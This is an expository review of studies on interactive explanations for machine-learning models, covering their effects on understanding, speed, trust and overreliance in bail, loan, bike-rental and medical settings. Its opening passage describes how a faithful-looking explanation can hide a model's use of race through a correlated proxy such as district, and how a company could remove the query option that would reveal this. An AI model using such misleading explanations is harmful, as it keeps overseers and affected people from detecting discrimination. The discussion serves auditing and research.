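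An explanation can hide a model's use of a forbidden feature when other features are correlated with it. Suppose a model refuses loans to members of an ethnic group, all of whom live in a district where nobody else lives. A rule that refuses everyone in that district matches every decision and never mentions ethnicity. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can mislead in this way even with perfect fidelity. They also show that such explanations exist whenever the acceptable features are enough to reconstruct the forbidden ones and simple rules can express the result.

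MUSE could also name the wrong feature without anyone intending to deceive. It uses only cases and the model's decisions, so if district and race predict those decisions equally well, its score doesn't favor the feature the model uses. A more direct check is to change only the race in a defendant's record and run the model again. This would have shown that the model in this experiment used race, which was one of its inputs, but it would not detect a model that used district as a substitute.

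As a remedy, Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest letting users question the model. They gave the remaining six students the ordinary version of MUSE, which can show how the model treats defendants of different races or genders when a user names those features. Only one of the six trusted the model. This is encouraging, but with six people the result is compatible with a true share of trusting users from under 1% to 64%. The students also knew which features to worry about, and the software let them ask about them. A company that wanted to hide its model's use of race could remove that option.

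## Whether interactive explanations improve understanding and decisions

The bail experiment suggests that people judge a model better when they can question it, but only six law students in the experiment could do this. Larger tests of interactive explanations have measured four outcomes: whether people prefer the tool, how fast they find facts with it, how well they understand the model, and how good their decisions are. A tool can improve one of these and worsen another. For example, a doctor might like a chatbot and get quick answers from it, but accept more of the model's wrong diagnoses.

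### Preference and speed

Interactive tools have done best on user preference and speed. In TalkToModel's user study, for example, most health workers preferred the chat to a dashboard, and participants took about half as long to answer each question with it.

Preferences were more divided among the five people with healthcare backgrounds who tried both a chat system and a dashboard in an October 2026 study by Barbu and colleagues. On five-point scales, the median participant rated the chat two points higher than the dashboard for ease of use, clarity and their own understanding of the system, but rated the two equally for trust and willingness to use them again. The participant with the most clinical experience gave both tools the same ratings.

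Three of the five also gave interviews, and all three wanted a single tool that combined the chat with the dashboard. One thought a dashboard more suitable for professional settings because it shows the user's expertise. Another participant, who worked in primary care in Estonia, pointed out that family doctors there don't have one of the measurements the model needs and record cholesterol in different units, problems that a better way of asking questions would not solve.

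Interaction without conversation can also help people search. *ExCritique*, from November 2026, describes a visual tool for checking an AI model's written explanations of its answers about images. Software scores each explanation in three ways, including whether the image supports its claims, and users can filter the examples by these scores. Sixteen AI researchers and practitioners, most of them PhD students, spent ten minutes with this tool and ten minutes with a spreadsheet-style page with the same information but no interactive filters.

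Participants flagged an average of 2.44 examples with possible problems with the tool and 1.69 with the page. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.04 to 1.47, so the true gain could be tiny. Participants did not open significantly more examples with the tool, which suggests that the filters led them to more suspicious ones. With the tool, one participant could find examples with a high score on one measure and a low score on another in "two clicks", but had to scroll through the spreadsheet to find them there. Nobody independently checked whether the flagged examples were faulty. Participants rated the two interfaces about equally for usability and workload.

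### Understanding the model

Researchers can test whether people understand a model by having them predict its output. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) did this in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, using a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. One group got a written report with all the available explanations. The other group could get the same explanations one at a time in a chat window, by clicking on questions such as which features mattered most or what would happen if one feature changed. Participants did not type their own questions, so the experiment tested the freedom to choose explanations rather than free conversation.

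Participants first guessed the income level of several people without help. They then studied the model's predictions for other cases, returned to the first set of people, and guessed what the model would predict for them. The dialogue and report groups started out about equal, but the dialogue group did better in the final round (p = 0.004). Based on the published test statistic, a random member of the dialogue group would outscore a random member of the report group about 65% of the time. But the dialogue group did not feel that they understood the model better.

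This is the clearest evidence that choosing one's own questions helps, because both groups had access to the same explanations. Its main weakness is that Mindlin and colleagues recruited 200 people but analysed only 107. They excluded people who rushed, failed attention checks, or justified their final answers with "work-life balance", a random feature that was always ranked least important in the explanations. Some of those people may have been careless, but others may have misunderstood the model, and the experiment was supposed to measure understanding.

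The researchers also compared the 15 dialogue users who improved most with the 15 who improved least. Those who improved most asked more often what would happen if a single feature changed, typically after finding out which features mattered most. Yet both groups rated the answers to these what-if questions as the least useful. More motivated people may have asked more questions, so the comparison does not prove that what-if answers teach people more. But it is a reason not to choose explanations by asking users which ones they find useful.

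People also understood more after questioning a hidden human expert or the Explanation Navigator, but neither experiment compared questioning with reading answers to common questions. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison in a preliminary study with 42 people whose jobs involve making decisions.

The participants predicted how many bikes people would rent in a given hour, with help from a model designed to be readable and a chart of how each feature contributes to its prediction. The researchers had deliberately trained the model on too little data, so it made systematic errors, such as predicting more rentals in high winds.

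Participants practised on 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly, and after each one they learned the true number of rentals. During practice, one group could question a language-model chatbot that had access to the bike-rental model. The other group had fixed written guidance on reading the charts, based on questions from a pretest. Both groups then predicted new cases without either form of help, and answered questions about how the model works and where it goes wrong.

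| | Chatbot | Written guidance | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction error, in rentals | 100.73 | 97.87 | 120.56 (the model alone) |
| Questions about the model answered correctly | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.20 (guessing) |
| Questions about its errors answered correctly | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.17 (guessing) |

None of the differences between the two groups was statistically significant. Both groups predicted rentals better than the model did, so they had learned to correct some of its errors or were using their own common sense about cycling.

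Kruschel and colleagues suggest several reasons why the chatbot made no measurable difference. Participants made only modest use of the help available, which would limit how much they could learn from the chatbot. The charts already showed exactly how the model worked, so participants had less to ask about than they would with a neural network. The study also had no group without help, so we can't tell whether the chatbot and the written guidance both helped or neither did.

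The researchers would not expect a much larger sample to change the result substantially, but their data don't support that much confidence. Their figures imply, with a 95% interval, that the chatbot could have lowered the average error by about 10 rentals or raised it by about 15. A reduction of 10 would matter, since participants beat the model by only 21 rentals. The study is stronger evidence that a chatbot has no large advantage over good written answers than that it has no advantage at all.

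### Decisions about loans

Understanding a model is useful to a loan officer mainly if it helps them decide when to follow its advice. Gaole He, Nilay Aishwarya and Ujwal Gadiraju tested this with 306 people in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*. Each participant judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, based on 11 features such as income and credit history. They first decided alone and named the three features that influenced them most. Then they saw the model's recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers chose the cases so that the model was right about seven applicants and wrong about three.

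Everyone received the model's recommendations, but the explanations differed between five groups of 61 or 62 people:

- no explanation;
- a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP, counterfactuals and a what-if tool;
- a chat that offered the same explanations through buttons and menus;
- an "evaluative" version of this chat, which steered users towards the three features they had named;
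- a chat run by GPT-4, a language model, which accepted typed questions and chose the explanations.

| | No explanation | Dashboard | Button chat | Evaluative chat | Language-model chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Final decisions that agreed with the model | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Switched when the model was right and they were wrong | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
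| Kept their answer when they were right and the model was wrong | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Average minutes for the whole study | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants got 64.5% of the decisions right overall, and every group averaged less than the model's 70%, so they would have done better on average by following every recommendation.

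Explanations led people to accept more of the model's correct recommendations but also more of its wrong ones, so the number of correct decisions barely changed. The averages in the table imply that people without explanations ended up agreeing with about 5.3 of the model's seven correct recommendations and 2.1 of its three wrong ones. People with the language-model chat agreed with about 6.1 of the correct ones and 2.8 of the wrong ones.

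Overreliance means following a model's advice when it is wrong. The fourth row of the table is the most direct measure of it, because it covers only cases where someone had the right answer and then saw a wrong recommendation. The score for keeping the right answer fell from 0.57 without explanations to 0.29 with the dashboard and 0.11 with the language-model chat. All four groups with explanations did significantly worse than the group without, and the language-model group also did significantly worse than the dashboard group. The button chat did not differ significantly from the dashboard, so a chat window alone was not enough to increase overreliance.

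These scores are rough because each person faced at most three such cases. The researchers added the language-model group later, outside their registered plan, and its members may have differed from the others in ways that random assignment would have evened out. But the drop from 0.57 to 0.29 does not depend on that group.

The explanations may have made wrong advice more convincing, since they can describe the model accurately even when the model is wrong about the applicant. The model was also highly confident in two of the three cases it got wrong. Someone who asked sensible questions about those cases could easily have found more reasons to agree with it.

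He and his colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth. They did not test this directly, for example by asking people to explain the model, but some of their results are consistent with it. People who said the explanations had improved their understanding were not significantly more accurate, but they agreed with the model more often and kept fewer of their own correct answers.

### Did conversation improve understanding?

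In the abstract of the loan paper, He and colleagues write that conversation can bring higher trust and a better understanding of the AI system than a dashboard, but their tests don't show this. They had predicted better understanding, found no significant difference between the groups' ratings of their own understanding, and concluded that the prediction had no support. People with explanations rated the model as more understandable and predictable than people without them did, but the chat groups did not differ significantly from the dashboard group on this or any other measure of trust. The abstract's claim rests on slightly higher averages that could be due to chance.

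The language-model group scored significantly lower than the other groups with explanations on what the paper calls an objective measure of understanding. This measure compares the three features that people said had influenced their own decision with SHAP's ranking of the features that had influenced the model. It is a questionable test of understanding. A loan officer who knows exactly which features the model relied on, but rejects its advice because those features are misleading in this case, would score low. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether understanding improved or worsened, and its results on reliance are more useful.

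The chats also took longer than the dashboard, partly because the software required chat users to view at least two kinds of explanation for each applicant. Even so, a tool that answers single questions quickly, as TalkToModel did, may not save time when people have to decide what to ask.

### How much explanations add to advice

The loan experiment's small effect on accuracy is in line with other research. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people chose between fixed options, such as approving or refusing a loan. People given both a model's advice and an explanation did better than people given no help by 0.52 standard deviations. They did better than people given only the advice by just 0.09 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). In the loan experiment, where accuracy had a standard deviation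 of about 11 percentage points, that smaller difference would be a gain of about one percentage point.

Even that estimate may be too high, because the gain was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but 0.05, and not statistically significant, in those with a low risk. When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the overall gain fell to 0.07, with an interval that included zero. The estimates were 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for explanations based on similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Giving people a different kind of explanation therefore doesn't reliably lead to better decisions.

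The meta-analysis does not separate interactive explanations from one-off ones, so it can't rule out that interaction helps. It also excludes studies that asked people to predict a model's output, the task on which Mindlin and colleagues found a benefit. People can get better at predicting a model's output without getting better at recognising its mistakes, because recognising mistakes also requires knowledge of the subject of the prediction, such as the applicant, the patient or the weather.

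### Experts and longer use

The doctors and policy researchers who complained in 2022 could object that these experiments tested the wrong people. The participants in the loan experiment were online workers, not loan officers, and most had no background in machine learning. An experienced doctor who sees that a model relied on an irrelevant measurement may know enough to overrule the model.

There is some evidence that explanations can improve decisions. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists used a model to look for lung lesions on chest X-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the software also highlighted the parts of the image that had influenced the model. They became more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when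 it was wrong, whereas people in the loan experiment became less likely to overrule wrong advice. The paper also cites a study in which explanations reduced overreliance, and another in which they made the joint decisions of people and models worse.

However, the radiologists had a one-off explanation, so their results show that experts can benefit from explanations but don't show whether asking questions helps. Experts can also misplace their trust. Barbu and colleagues describe a study of 223 dermatologists in which some relied too much on a model's advice and others too little, partly depending on how much they said they trusted it. None of the experiments described here compared the decisions doctors make about patients when they have a conversational explainer with those they make without one.

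Another objection is that an hour is too short. Practitioners may work with the same model for months and gradually learn where it fails. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that research on how people work with AI should build in and test such learning. In the loan experiment, the language-model group's confidence in their final decisions rose and then fell over the ten cases. This suggested to He and colleagues that people had become overconfident and then corrected themselves. The correction might have continued with more cases.

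Besides time, people may need to find out when the model was wrong. In the bike-rental study, participants saw the true number of rentals after every practice case and later beat the model. The loan study reports no such feedback, and its participants did worse than the model. The two tasks differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference in results to feedback alone. But a hospital that wants doctors to learn a model's weaknesses could start by showing them what happened to earlier patients, with or without a chatbot. Haag excluded studies that gave people explanations only after a decision, to help them learn for the next one, so the small average effect doesn't apply to this use.

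### Evidence against the user's view

An assistant could also give people evidence for and against their own decisions, instead of defending the model's recommendation. Tim Miller, whose survey of how people explain things to each other supports interactive explanation, has since proposed this approach, which he calls "evaluative AI". A doctor who suspects pneumonia could ask what supports that diagnosis and what counts against it, and then weigh the answers herself.

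The evaluative chat in the loan experiment was meant to test this idea. If someone had named income as a reason for their decision, the chat might suggest looking at how income affects the model's predictions in general. After displaying a SHAP chart, it told users what the chart showed about the features they had named. The evaluative chat did not significantly change trust, accuracy or reliance compared with the ordinary button chat. The score for keeping a correct answer against wrong advice was 0.26 with the evaluative chat and 0.23 with the button chat.

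The result counts against this particular chat more than against Miller's proposal. Telling users that their reasons differ from the model's gives them no evidence about whether the applicant will repay the loan. Because the message treats the model as the standard, it may push a user who was right towards the wrong answer when the model is wrong. Participants had also seen the model's recommendation before they began to explore the evidence.

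Asking people to think before they see the advice did not solve the problem either. He and colleagues cite earlier work in which such measures, called "cognitive forcing", reduced overreliance. But in the loan experiment, everyone had to commit to an answer before seeing the recommendation, and those with explanations still gave up most of their correct answers when the model disagreed.

A closer test of Miller's idea would hide the model's recommendation and present evidence on both sides, such as past applicants with similar finances who repaid their loans and others who defaulted. It would also include enough of the model's errors to measure whether each person can recognise them.
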